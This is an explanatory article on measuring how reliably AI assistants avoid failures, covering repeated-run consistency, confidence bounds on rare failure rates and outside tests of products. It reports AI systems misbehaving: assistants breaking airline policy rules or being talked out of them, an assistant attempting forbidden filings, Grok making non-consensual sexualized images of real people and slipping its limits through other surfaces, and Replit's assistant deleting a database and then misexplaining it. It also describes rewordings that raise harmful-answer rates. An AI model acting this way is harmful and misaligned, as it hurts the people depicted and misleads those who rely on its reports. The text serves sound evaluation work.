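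The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants that requires web searches, files or calculations, and the airline part of τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so the main results use only the remaining 26. Every model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. The paraphrases imitated the typing errors and abbreviations of real users. In separate runs, the researchers made about a fifth of tool calls fail, or changed the names and formats of data.

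Overall reliability rose only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to nil on GAIA. Outcomes were inconsistent for every model, and an assistant that could solve a task often failed when it tried again. The assistants usually took similar kinds of actions from one run to the next, but in a different order. This matters when a rule requires a particular order, as when a bank must check a customer's identity before opening an account. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

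Most models coped well with changed data formats, as they did with technical faults. The effect of rewording depended on the task as well as the model. Most of the leading models handled it well on the airline tasks, but several handled it much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service assistant has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading may still lead to the right one, while an open-ended search can drift further off course. If they are right, a company can make its assistant more reliable by giving it fewer choices.

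The confidence that newer models reported was more accurate overall, but on GAIA it did not get better at identifying which answers were wrong. If an assistant succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average, but a company could not use it to decide which cases are uncertain enough to send to an employee, because it is the same for every case.

On the airline tasks, the researchers checked whether the assistant made unauthorized changes, got amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk it out of a policy. The most recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

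The study is the broadest of its kind, but it includes only 26 airline tasks, and the researchers connected the models to tools in only one way for each set of tasks. A company's own product could do better or worse with the same model. The researchers also point out that running the models at temperature zero removes one source of variation, so assistants that run at a higher temperature may behave less consistently than the results suggest.

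### Objections

A buyer can't infer how assistants rank on tasks passed every time from how they rank on average. In results from Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-6 Astra by seven percentage points on average but passed 103 fewer tasks on all 20 attempts. Other results give some support to the argument that separate reliability tests will become unnecessary as models improve. The weakest models passed almost no task on all 20 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 had both the best average and the most tasks passed every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument only for a model with 100% accuracy, which is perfectly consistent because it always succeeds.

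Training can also improve reliability without adding much capability. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B further training on similar tasks, and its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found that the difference was no longer statistically significant in pass@5 and had almost disappeared in pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes do.

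Variation can be useful. Someone who asks for ten names for a café wants different names the next time, and an assistant that can reach an answer by several routes may cope better when one of them fails. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out any score that conflicts with a product's purpose. This justifies varied wording and, in some products, varied steps, but it doesn't excuse inconsistency when a company has promised to follow a rule, because no customer benefits from a refund limit that applies only on some days.

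The safety results are less reliable than the rest because Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the records of each conversation and judge whether the assistant had broken a rule. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is older than most of the models it judged. The researchers list this as a limitation and want people to check such judgments in future work. The fall in violations is probably real, since it is large and appears in the best models of all three developers, but the exact rates are less trustworthy. The consistency results on the airline tasks don't depend on GPT-4o, because software compares the database with the correct final state. A company can avoid most of this problem by using software to compare payments with approvals when it measures rule-breaking.

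Consistency also doesn't help when an assistant is wrong every time, like the one that always refunded €150. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts, and the consistency formula gives each of those tasks a perfect 1. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, found that failures on one type of task recurred from one attempt to the next. The best of the 13 assistants got every decision right on all three attempts at 11% of these tasks, and 11 assistants did not manage this on any of them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an assistant can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user does not share.

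One advantage of consistent failure is that a single test of the right task reveals it, and an engineer can then reproduce it. A company that reports a consistency score should still give the share of tasks the assistant got right every time. The pass^k metric gives this share as a single number, because a task the assistant always fails adds nothing to it.

### Minimum scores before use

None of these measures establishes what score is good enough. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks decide this before running the tests. The September 2026 working draft comes from a group organized around MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, and its first author formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks. In April 2026, US banking regulators had excluded generative AI from their guidance on managing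 model risk, which left banks without a common standard.

Under the proposal, a bank writes a profile for each assistant it uses. The profile states how much the assistant does without a person, what work and customers it covers, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The bank also sets floors, which are minimum results for particular measures. Hsu and colleagues take most of the measures from Rabanser and colleagues, including success across repeated runs, consistency across equivalent requests and compliance with rules. The proposal doesn't combine the measures into one score. If the assistant misses a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the assistant did on average.

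One of their examples is an assistant that investigates alerts about possible money laundering and recommends what to do. It may read case files and draft a report, and an employee must approve its recommendation before anyone acts on it. These are its floors:

- It never attempts to close a case, file a report with the authorities or contact a customer.
- It invents no facts in its drafts.
- It recognizes cases outside its assigned work at a rate above a set threshold.
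- It passes a check on how it handles customer data.

The first floor counts attempts, so the assistant would fail it even if the bank's software blocked every one. Blocked attempts matter, even if they harm nobody, because they show that only the software is preventing the model from making a forbidden filing. The bank would want to know that before changing the software. The profile is valid for one month or until the bank changes the model, the tools or the controls, whichever comes first.

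The proposal also calls for testing the employees who approve the assistant's work. If they accept nearly everything within seconds, the profile must describe the assistant as more independent than its settings suggest. To measure how carefully employees review recommendations, the bank can add harmless but incorrect ones to the queue, count how many they catch, and block any they miss before those take effect.

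A reliability profile can exist without anyone having tested the assistant. At the lowest level, the bank only compiles its own documents and settings. At the second level the bank tests the assistant, and at the third an independent assessor tests it. An observer told that an assistant has a reliability profile should ask for its level, its floors and the date on which the bank set them. A bank that chose its floors after seeing the results could set each one just below the assistant's score.

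The draft gives no numerical thresholds, and Hsu and colleagues list the number of repeated runs among their open questions. Floors that forbid even one failure are therefore seriously incomplete, because the chance of passing depends on the number of runs. An assistant that attempts a forbidden filing in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of passing a test of five runs, but a 37% chance of passing a test of 100.

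## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

A test of 100 runs with no failures leaves a failure rate of 1% plausible but rules out much higher rates. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For 100 runs, that chance is about three in 100,000 at a failure rate of 10%, and just under 5% at a failure rate of 3%.

Testers usually reject a rate if it would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound. For a test with no failures, the calculation is

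(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n once n passes about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A company with 1,000 clean runs can defend a claim that its failure rate is below 0.3%, but not a claim that it is below 0.1%.

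The 95% means that if testers used this method on many assistants, the bound would be too low for at most about 5% of them. It is not the probability that a particular assistant's failure rate lies below the bound. That probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. The margin of error used in opinion polls doesn't work here because it is calculated from the variation in the results. A test without failures has no variation, so the margin would be zero.

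### When the test finds some failures

The same reasoning works for a test with failures, and statisticians call the result the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Suppose testers hold 50 independent conversations with the invented shop's assistant, and it breaks the refund rule in one of them. The observed rate is 2%. The upper bound is the rate at which one breach or none would occur 5% of the time:

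(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.05

You can solve this by trial and error in a spreadsheet, which gives 9.14%. At that rate, the chance of no breach is 0.8% and the chance of exactly one is 4.2%, which add up to 5%. The shop therefore can't use this test to claim a rate below 5%, although it observed a rate of only 2%.

A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which gives 0.05% to 10.6% for the same test. The one-sided bound suits a claim of "fewer than" because such a claim concerns only the upper limit. Even a large test leaves a wide interval when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs, for which the two-sided interval is about 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 100,000.

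These are the numbers of independent tests that a claim needs at the 95% level:

| Claimed failure rate | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.3 million |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose a company plans 300,000 runs, finds one failure, and continues to 474,000 in the hope of finding no more. An assistant that fails exactly once in 100,000 runs would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension would raise that chance. An observer should ask when the company decided how long to test.

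### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies' hospital software drafts summaries of patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These limits are equal, and both fall in the third row of the table.

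In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces, which paid no penalty. His office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending Pieces their patients' data. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output in the next five years, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, and it may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods.

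In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, reported in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It says the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and deals only with how it reports hallucinations, using a severity scale developed for the purpose. It adds that the industry has no common scale. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the rate was false. These two outlets' reports of the allegation and the denial don't include a count of the summaries checked and the errors found, so a reader can't tell who is right.

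To support "fewer than 1 in 100,000", Pieces would need about 300,000 independent, correctly checked summaries without a severe error, or about 474,000 with only one such error. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, enough for such a test. At a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would have contained a severe error.

Checking the summaries is much harder. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, described in Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that speed, labeling 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 230 people. Looking only for severe errors would be faster. Pieces could also point out that clinicians read the summaries anyway. Its publicity quotes a hospital executive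 on how few edits they make, but this is weak evidence of few errors, because a busy doctor may not notice that a summary left something out or got it wrong.

The company's earlier claim would have needed far fewer checks to support. When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its first million summaries, it gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or 1 in 1,000, which about 3,000 checks with no severe hallucinations would support. The top of the same announcement gives the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. The later figure of ".001%" looks almost the same but is a hundred times smaller. The software may have improved that much, and the chief executive was already predicting fewer than one severe error in a million. Even so, a hospital comparing the two figures should have asked for the test behind the later one.

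### Several answers from one conversation

The table assumes independent tests, but answers in one conversation tend to fail together. If the assistant misunderstands a refund policy in its second answer, it will probably repeat the mistake in its third. The usual correction is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same conversation. A correlation of 0 means that the answers are independent, and 1 means that a conversation fails completely or not at all. With 20 answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. A company that tested 10,000 answers in 500 such conversations has the equivalent of about 1,500 independent tests. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 2 million clean answers.

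Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, roughly 14 per patient, and a wrong diagnosis in one summary could easily carry over into the next. Nobody has published the correlation between errors in the same patient's summaries. If it were also 0.3, the million summaries would provide as much information as about 204,000 independent ones. Even if clinicians had checked every summary and found no severe error, the upper bound on the severe error rate would be about 1.5 in 100,000, which is above the advertised rate.

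A tester who finds no failures can't estimate from the results how correlated the answers within a conversation are. The safest remedy is to check one randomly chosen answer from each conversation, or to count whole conversations and state the claimed failure rate per conversation. The same problem arises when testers repeat tasks to calculate pass^k, because 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks are not 1,000 independent tests of the assistant.

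### Graders' mistakes

The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the outputs is always right. Let s be the share of real failures that a grader catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the share of outputs it flags is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 2% of good conversations, and flags 6% of all the shop's conversations. The corrected failure rate is (6% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 4.5%.

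The correction doesn't work when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a grader catches 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, then 300,000 outputs would include about three real failures and produce about 1,500 false alarms. The measured failure rate would be about 0.5%, roughly 500 times the true one. Subtracting the expected false alarms wouldn't reveal the three failures, because the number of false alarms typically varies by about 39 in either direction by chance. The tester would also have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Measuring it with a standard error of 1 in 200,000, half the true failure rate, would take about 200 million outputs already known to be good.

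Having experts review everything the grader flags is more practical. At 92 minutes each, 1,500 flagged summaries would take 2,300 hours instead of 460,000. Hospitals might accept that workload, and Mendel sells a system, Hypercube, that could do the first pass. Clinical Trials Arena reports that Hypercube tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations, which expert review would correct.

Experts who review only the outputs a grader flags won't find the failures it missed, so a less accurate grader has to check more outputs to support the same claim. If the test finds no failures, a claim that would take 300,000 outputs with a perfect grader takes about 333,000 with one that catches 90% of failures, and 600,000 with one that catches half. Testers can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs. If they plant 50 and the grader catches them all, it could still miss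 up to about 6% of errors by the rule of three, and more if real errors are subtler than the planted ones.

### Test inputs and real use

A confidence bound applies only to the kind of inputs the tester sampled. In its 2023 announcement, Pieces said its software would soon go live in pediatric hospitals. Tests completed before that launch would have included no summaries from those hospitals, however many summaries the company had checked. If one summary in 20 later came from a new setting, and one in 1,000 of those contained a severe error, the overall rate of severe errors would be 5 in 100,000 even if no other summary contained one.

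Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of setting. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. The paper estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million attempts. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. This is an extreme case from a small model, but a tester who repeated only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

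In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published guidance that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. A company can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely by asking each question many times, but it will remain less certain about generalized accuracy because the questions are only a sample. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

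Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method gave narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

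The method can also show whether to repeat old questions or write new ones. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of reasoning problems, logic problems and puzzles about tables of data, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on the table puzzles varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to another. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do better to add new table puzzles than to repeat the old ones.

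NIST's guidance covers accuracy on exam-like tests, not failure rates of 1 in 100,000. A "generalized" result extends only to questions similar to those in the test, so a company still has to show separately that its test questions resemble the ones its customers ask.

### From a rate to a number of failures

In a product that handles 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. That may be acceptable if each failure is a clumsily worded refusal, but not if each is a wrong drug dose in a patient's record. A company that publishes a failure rate should therefore also publish how many conversations its product handles.

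A failure rate is an average. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, but none on about 37% of days.

A test can also miss a kind of failure completely, and customers may then discover it within hours. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a kind of failure occurs with frequency ε, the chance that it never appears in m tests but appears at least once in N real uses is

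(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose the failure rate is 1 in a million, the company runs 300,000 tests, and customers hold 10 million conversations on the first day. The formula gives a 74% chance that the tests find no failures but customers encounter at least one that day. The company's claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 would still be true.

### What testing cannot establish

Engineers who build aircraft software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems whose failure could kill people, where the target might be one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

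Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and engineers multiply the versions' failure rates. This is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence at such low rates is as infeasible as testing the whole system. The same objection applies when a company multiplies the miss rates of two AI safeguards.

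Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that if an observer knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, the program has roughly an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. By the same reasoning, 300,000 clean summaries would give only about a 50% chance that the next 300,000 would be clean.

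AI companies can test faster than aircraft engineers could because they can run thousands of conversations at once. An assistant with 10 million conversations a day accumulates 3 billion in 300 days. Companies can therefore test claims of a 1 in 100,000 failure rate, and may be able to test claims of 1 in a million if grading is cheap and accurate. Testing a claim of 1 in a billion is not realistic, because somebody would have to grade billions of conversations correctly and the company would have to leave the product unchanged for most of a year. A new model or system prompt can change the failure rate, and the count would then have to restart.

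For rarer failures, a company needs evidence other than a count of clean tests. A reviewer can check the shop's refund limit by reading the payment code, but reading the code can't verify a promise that depends on what the model writes.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Several newer methods reduce the amount of testing by adding assumptions. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. They alter a model's internal calculations to create a version that gives harmful answers more readily, and sample answers from that version. A second model judges which answers are harmful. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

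probability that the real model writes it ÷ probability that the unsafe version writes it

If the real model would write a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version writes it once in ten, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer would appear about 50 times. Those appearances count as 0.05 failures, and 0.05 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably have found no failures.

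In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison is imprecise for rare failures, because even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.048% to 0.184%. The method also depends on the judge, and it needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed product. They tested it on small models answering single messages, without the long reasoning or tool use of current assistants.

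A single refusal is weak evidence that a model always refuses that request. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once under greedy decoding. When it answered each request 10,000 times using ordinary sampling at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

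Other methods extrapolate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* counts failures under conditions that make them more common and extends a line to the conditions of interest. Its uncertainty bands widen with distance but don't allow for the possibility that the line bends. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one:

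1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the number of requests.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The result is a forecast for the worst request the model is likely to receive. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate could warn a developer to expect trouble, but they are too imprecise to check an advertised rate. Across their main tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It assumes that test and real requests come from the same distribution, and a few unusual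 requests among the top ten can change the forecast. The models tested were also from the Claude 3 generation, which is now old.

Research on still rarer failures is at an early stage. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine successive steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance have a combined chance of 1 in a billion. They tested the method only on models with one to four layers, and the failure they measured was the output of a particular token. Some of the older methods they compared often found no input that caused the failure and estimated its probability as exactly zero. Others tended to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable when a missed failure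 could be catastrophic, so an observer should ask whether a company's method tends to overestimate or underestimate.

Testers also need to know how likely the failures they haven't found are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the combined probability of all the failure types the test hasn't yet revealed. The bound remains valid whenever the tester stops, so extending a test after a bad result doesn't invalidate it. To check the bound, the researchers drew 3,000 sessions from 4,961 records of coding work and repeated this 1,000 times. They could calculate the true probability of unseen failures because they knew the type of every failure in the records. A company testing a new product doesn't have this information, and it must also assume that its test sessions resemble future ones.

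OpenAI has tried to avoid unrealistic test inputs by using real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI counts the failures in the new answers to make a forecast, then compares it with actual use after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the company fixed its predictions before looking at the usage data, so it could not adjust them afterwards.

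Finding new kinds of failure this way takes more conversations than the rule of three suggests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's auditors will notice any new type that appears at least ten times. The company needs about 1.57 million conversations for a 95% chance that a type with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 appears that often, five times as many as it needs for the type to appear once. It needs even more to catch several new types at once. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), an unofficial summary, puts the method's lower limit at 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is less likely when the new model can do more.

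## Testing the product from outside, as a user

OpenAI had access to 1.3 million real conversations that it could use to forecast its models' failures, but an outside observer usually has only a customer account. With that account, the observer can test the finished product, including its system prompt, classifiers and permissions, whereas many published failure rates describe the model alone. However, the observer has to write the test messages, and the results may depend as much on those messages as on the product.

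In 2026, reporters, two nonprofit groups and a US government agency tested well-known assistants this way. The procedure below would have settled several of the arguments that followed those tests.

### A procedure for an outside test

1. **Fix the claim and the scoring rules before sending the first message.** The rules should cover awkward outcomes, such as an error message or a reply that does two things at once. When researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers in 2025, ChatGPT typically warned them against a risky activity and then gave them a detailed plan for it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. A scorer who read only the opening lines would have passed those replies.
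2. **Choose inputs that represent the people in the claim.** For a claim about ordinary customers, ask real customers to share the requests they have sent, and draw from those at random. Keep any messages written to cause trouble in a separate set.
3. **Use a fresh account for each run, and repeat part of the test on older accounts.** Earlier messages can change how an assistant replies, and a company may suspend an account that sends alarming ones. Most customers don't have new accounts, though, and some safeguards depend on an account's history.
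4. **Cover every surface in the claim.** The phone app, the website and an assistant's public replies on a social network can have different safeguards. So can the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model.
5. **Repeat each input**, at least five times and in a new conversation each time.
6. **Have two people score every reply separately**, without knowing which product, version or round it came from.
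7. **Keep full records.** Save the exact messages, the complete replies, the time, the country, the settings and the age of the account.
8. **Send the same inputs to rival products in the same week.**
9. **Show the company the results, and retest after any fix it announces.** Hold back a random half of the inputs from the first round, because a company can fix the examples it has seen without fixing the problem.

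The share of replies on which two scorers agree can be misleadingly high. If each of them passes 90% of replies, they would agree on 82% even if they scored at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the scorers agree on 90% of replies and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. When kappa is as low as 0.44, the testers should rewrite their scoring rules and practice on replies that won't count toward the results.

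### Grok's limits on sexualized images

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real women and some children. X, Musk's social network, announced new limits. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais) reports that X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes narrower limits, which blocked such images in public posts on X and added restrictions in unspecified places where the content is illegal. A tester who got Grok to make such an image in a private chat would disprove the first claim but not necessarily the second.

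*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, February 3) describes a test of Grok by nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told it that the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Other testers could copy this design without harming strangers, because everyone in the photographs was taking part in the test.

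The chatbot produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) on January 14–16 and 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27–28. But Grok's public account on X no longer produced such images in the large numbers it had before. The limits seem to have had an effect on the public account, and a tester who checked only that account might have concluded that they worked everywhere.

The reporters sent the second batch five days after they first asked for comment, so the company had time to change something. Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes in policy or chance. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because even if Grok had not changed, two batches of these sizes would differ by this much between 10% and 16% of the time, depending on the statistical test. A larger second batch with exactly the same requests would have given a clearer answer.

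In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. That 69% is the share of successful requests that included a warning, not the rate at which Grok ignored warnings. Calculating that rate requires the total number of requests that included a warning. Ten requests failed, and any number of them could have included one, so the total was between 31 and 41. Grok therefore complied with at least about 76% of the requests that included a warning.

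The compliance rate also depends on how the tester scores failed requests. Across both batches, 24 requests produced no sexualized image of the person, but only seven of those brought a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases Grok didn't respond, gave a generic error or drew somebody else. Grok complied with 76% of requests if the tester counts those unexplained cases as refusals, and 91% if the tester leaves them out. Either rule is defensible, but a tester who chose between them after seeing the results could pick the more dramatic number.

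Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. This makes it hard to argue that current technology can't recognize such requests. But the result doesn't show that these products would refuse every similar request, since the reporters were investigating Grok and had no reason to look for wording that worked on the others.

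xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the same automated-looking reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company answered detailed questions. A better reply was available. X could have pointed to its wording, if it had promised limits only on public posts, or objected that nine reporters inventing cruel scenarios are not typical users. The second objection would be correct about the rate. It would be no defense of a promise that Grok will not edit real people's pictures in this way, because one image in a situation that the promise covers refutes it.

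The research group AI Forensics studied real use instead. Desmarais reports that it analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. It also found that people could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's own website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. These conversations are better evidence of what people used Grok for than the reporters' requests, but weaker evidence of how often the safeguard failed, because a sexual image of an invented person may break no rule, and a count of images leaves out the requests that Grok refused. Desmarais' article doesn't explain how AI Forensics obtained the conversations. If users had shared them publicly, those users may differ from people who don't share theirs.

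On January 20, Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image. Grok refused and wrote that users could no longer "reliably generate" such images. A single refusal is consistent with Reuters' results, in which about one request in four failed. Grok's description of its own safeguards is no more reliable than the explanation Replit's assistant gave for deleting a database.

### ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers

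On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The advertised features include notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these promises with more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology.

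The Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts. Some safeguards held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, ChatGPT also generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But it was less reliable at recognizing when a teenager needed outside help. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account by a member of the Institute's team, gives these results for the prompts that clinicians had flagged as warranting a crisis resource:

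| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

ChatGPT also became more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult. The Institute's headline result is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch. Since 77% of the replies named no hotline, the Institute must have accepted other kinds of referral. If it had required a hotline, it would have counted more than three in four referrals as missed, based on the same replies.

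Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 prompts warranted a crisis resource. If the Institute used all 251 in each round and the replies were independent, a fall from 33% to 23% would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The fall is probably real, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI may have changed the model or its classifiers between rounds for reasons unrelated to the teen mode. The Institute notes that OpenAI introduced the features gradually, so testers could have checked whether the teen mode was responsible by comparing accounts with and without it on the same day.

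OpenAI told Fried that, in its own larger-scale data, the hotline resources displayed to users under 18 increased during the period studied. Both results could be true, because the number of hotlines ChatGPT displays can rise when more teenagers use it or more of them mention a crisis, even if the share of crisis messages that get a hotline falls. OpenAI could answer the Institute by publishing that share and its definition of a message that warrants a hotline.

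#### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts are better measured per conversation or account than per prompt. Tech Times UK's headline figure of two alerts across 450 prompts should not be read as a 0.4% success rate, because psychiatrists had judged that 199 of those prompts did not warrant even a crisis resource, and a working system would presumably send one alert per worrying conversation, not one per message. On more than a dozen newly created accounts, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

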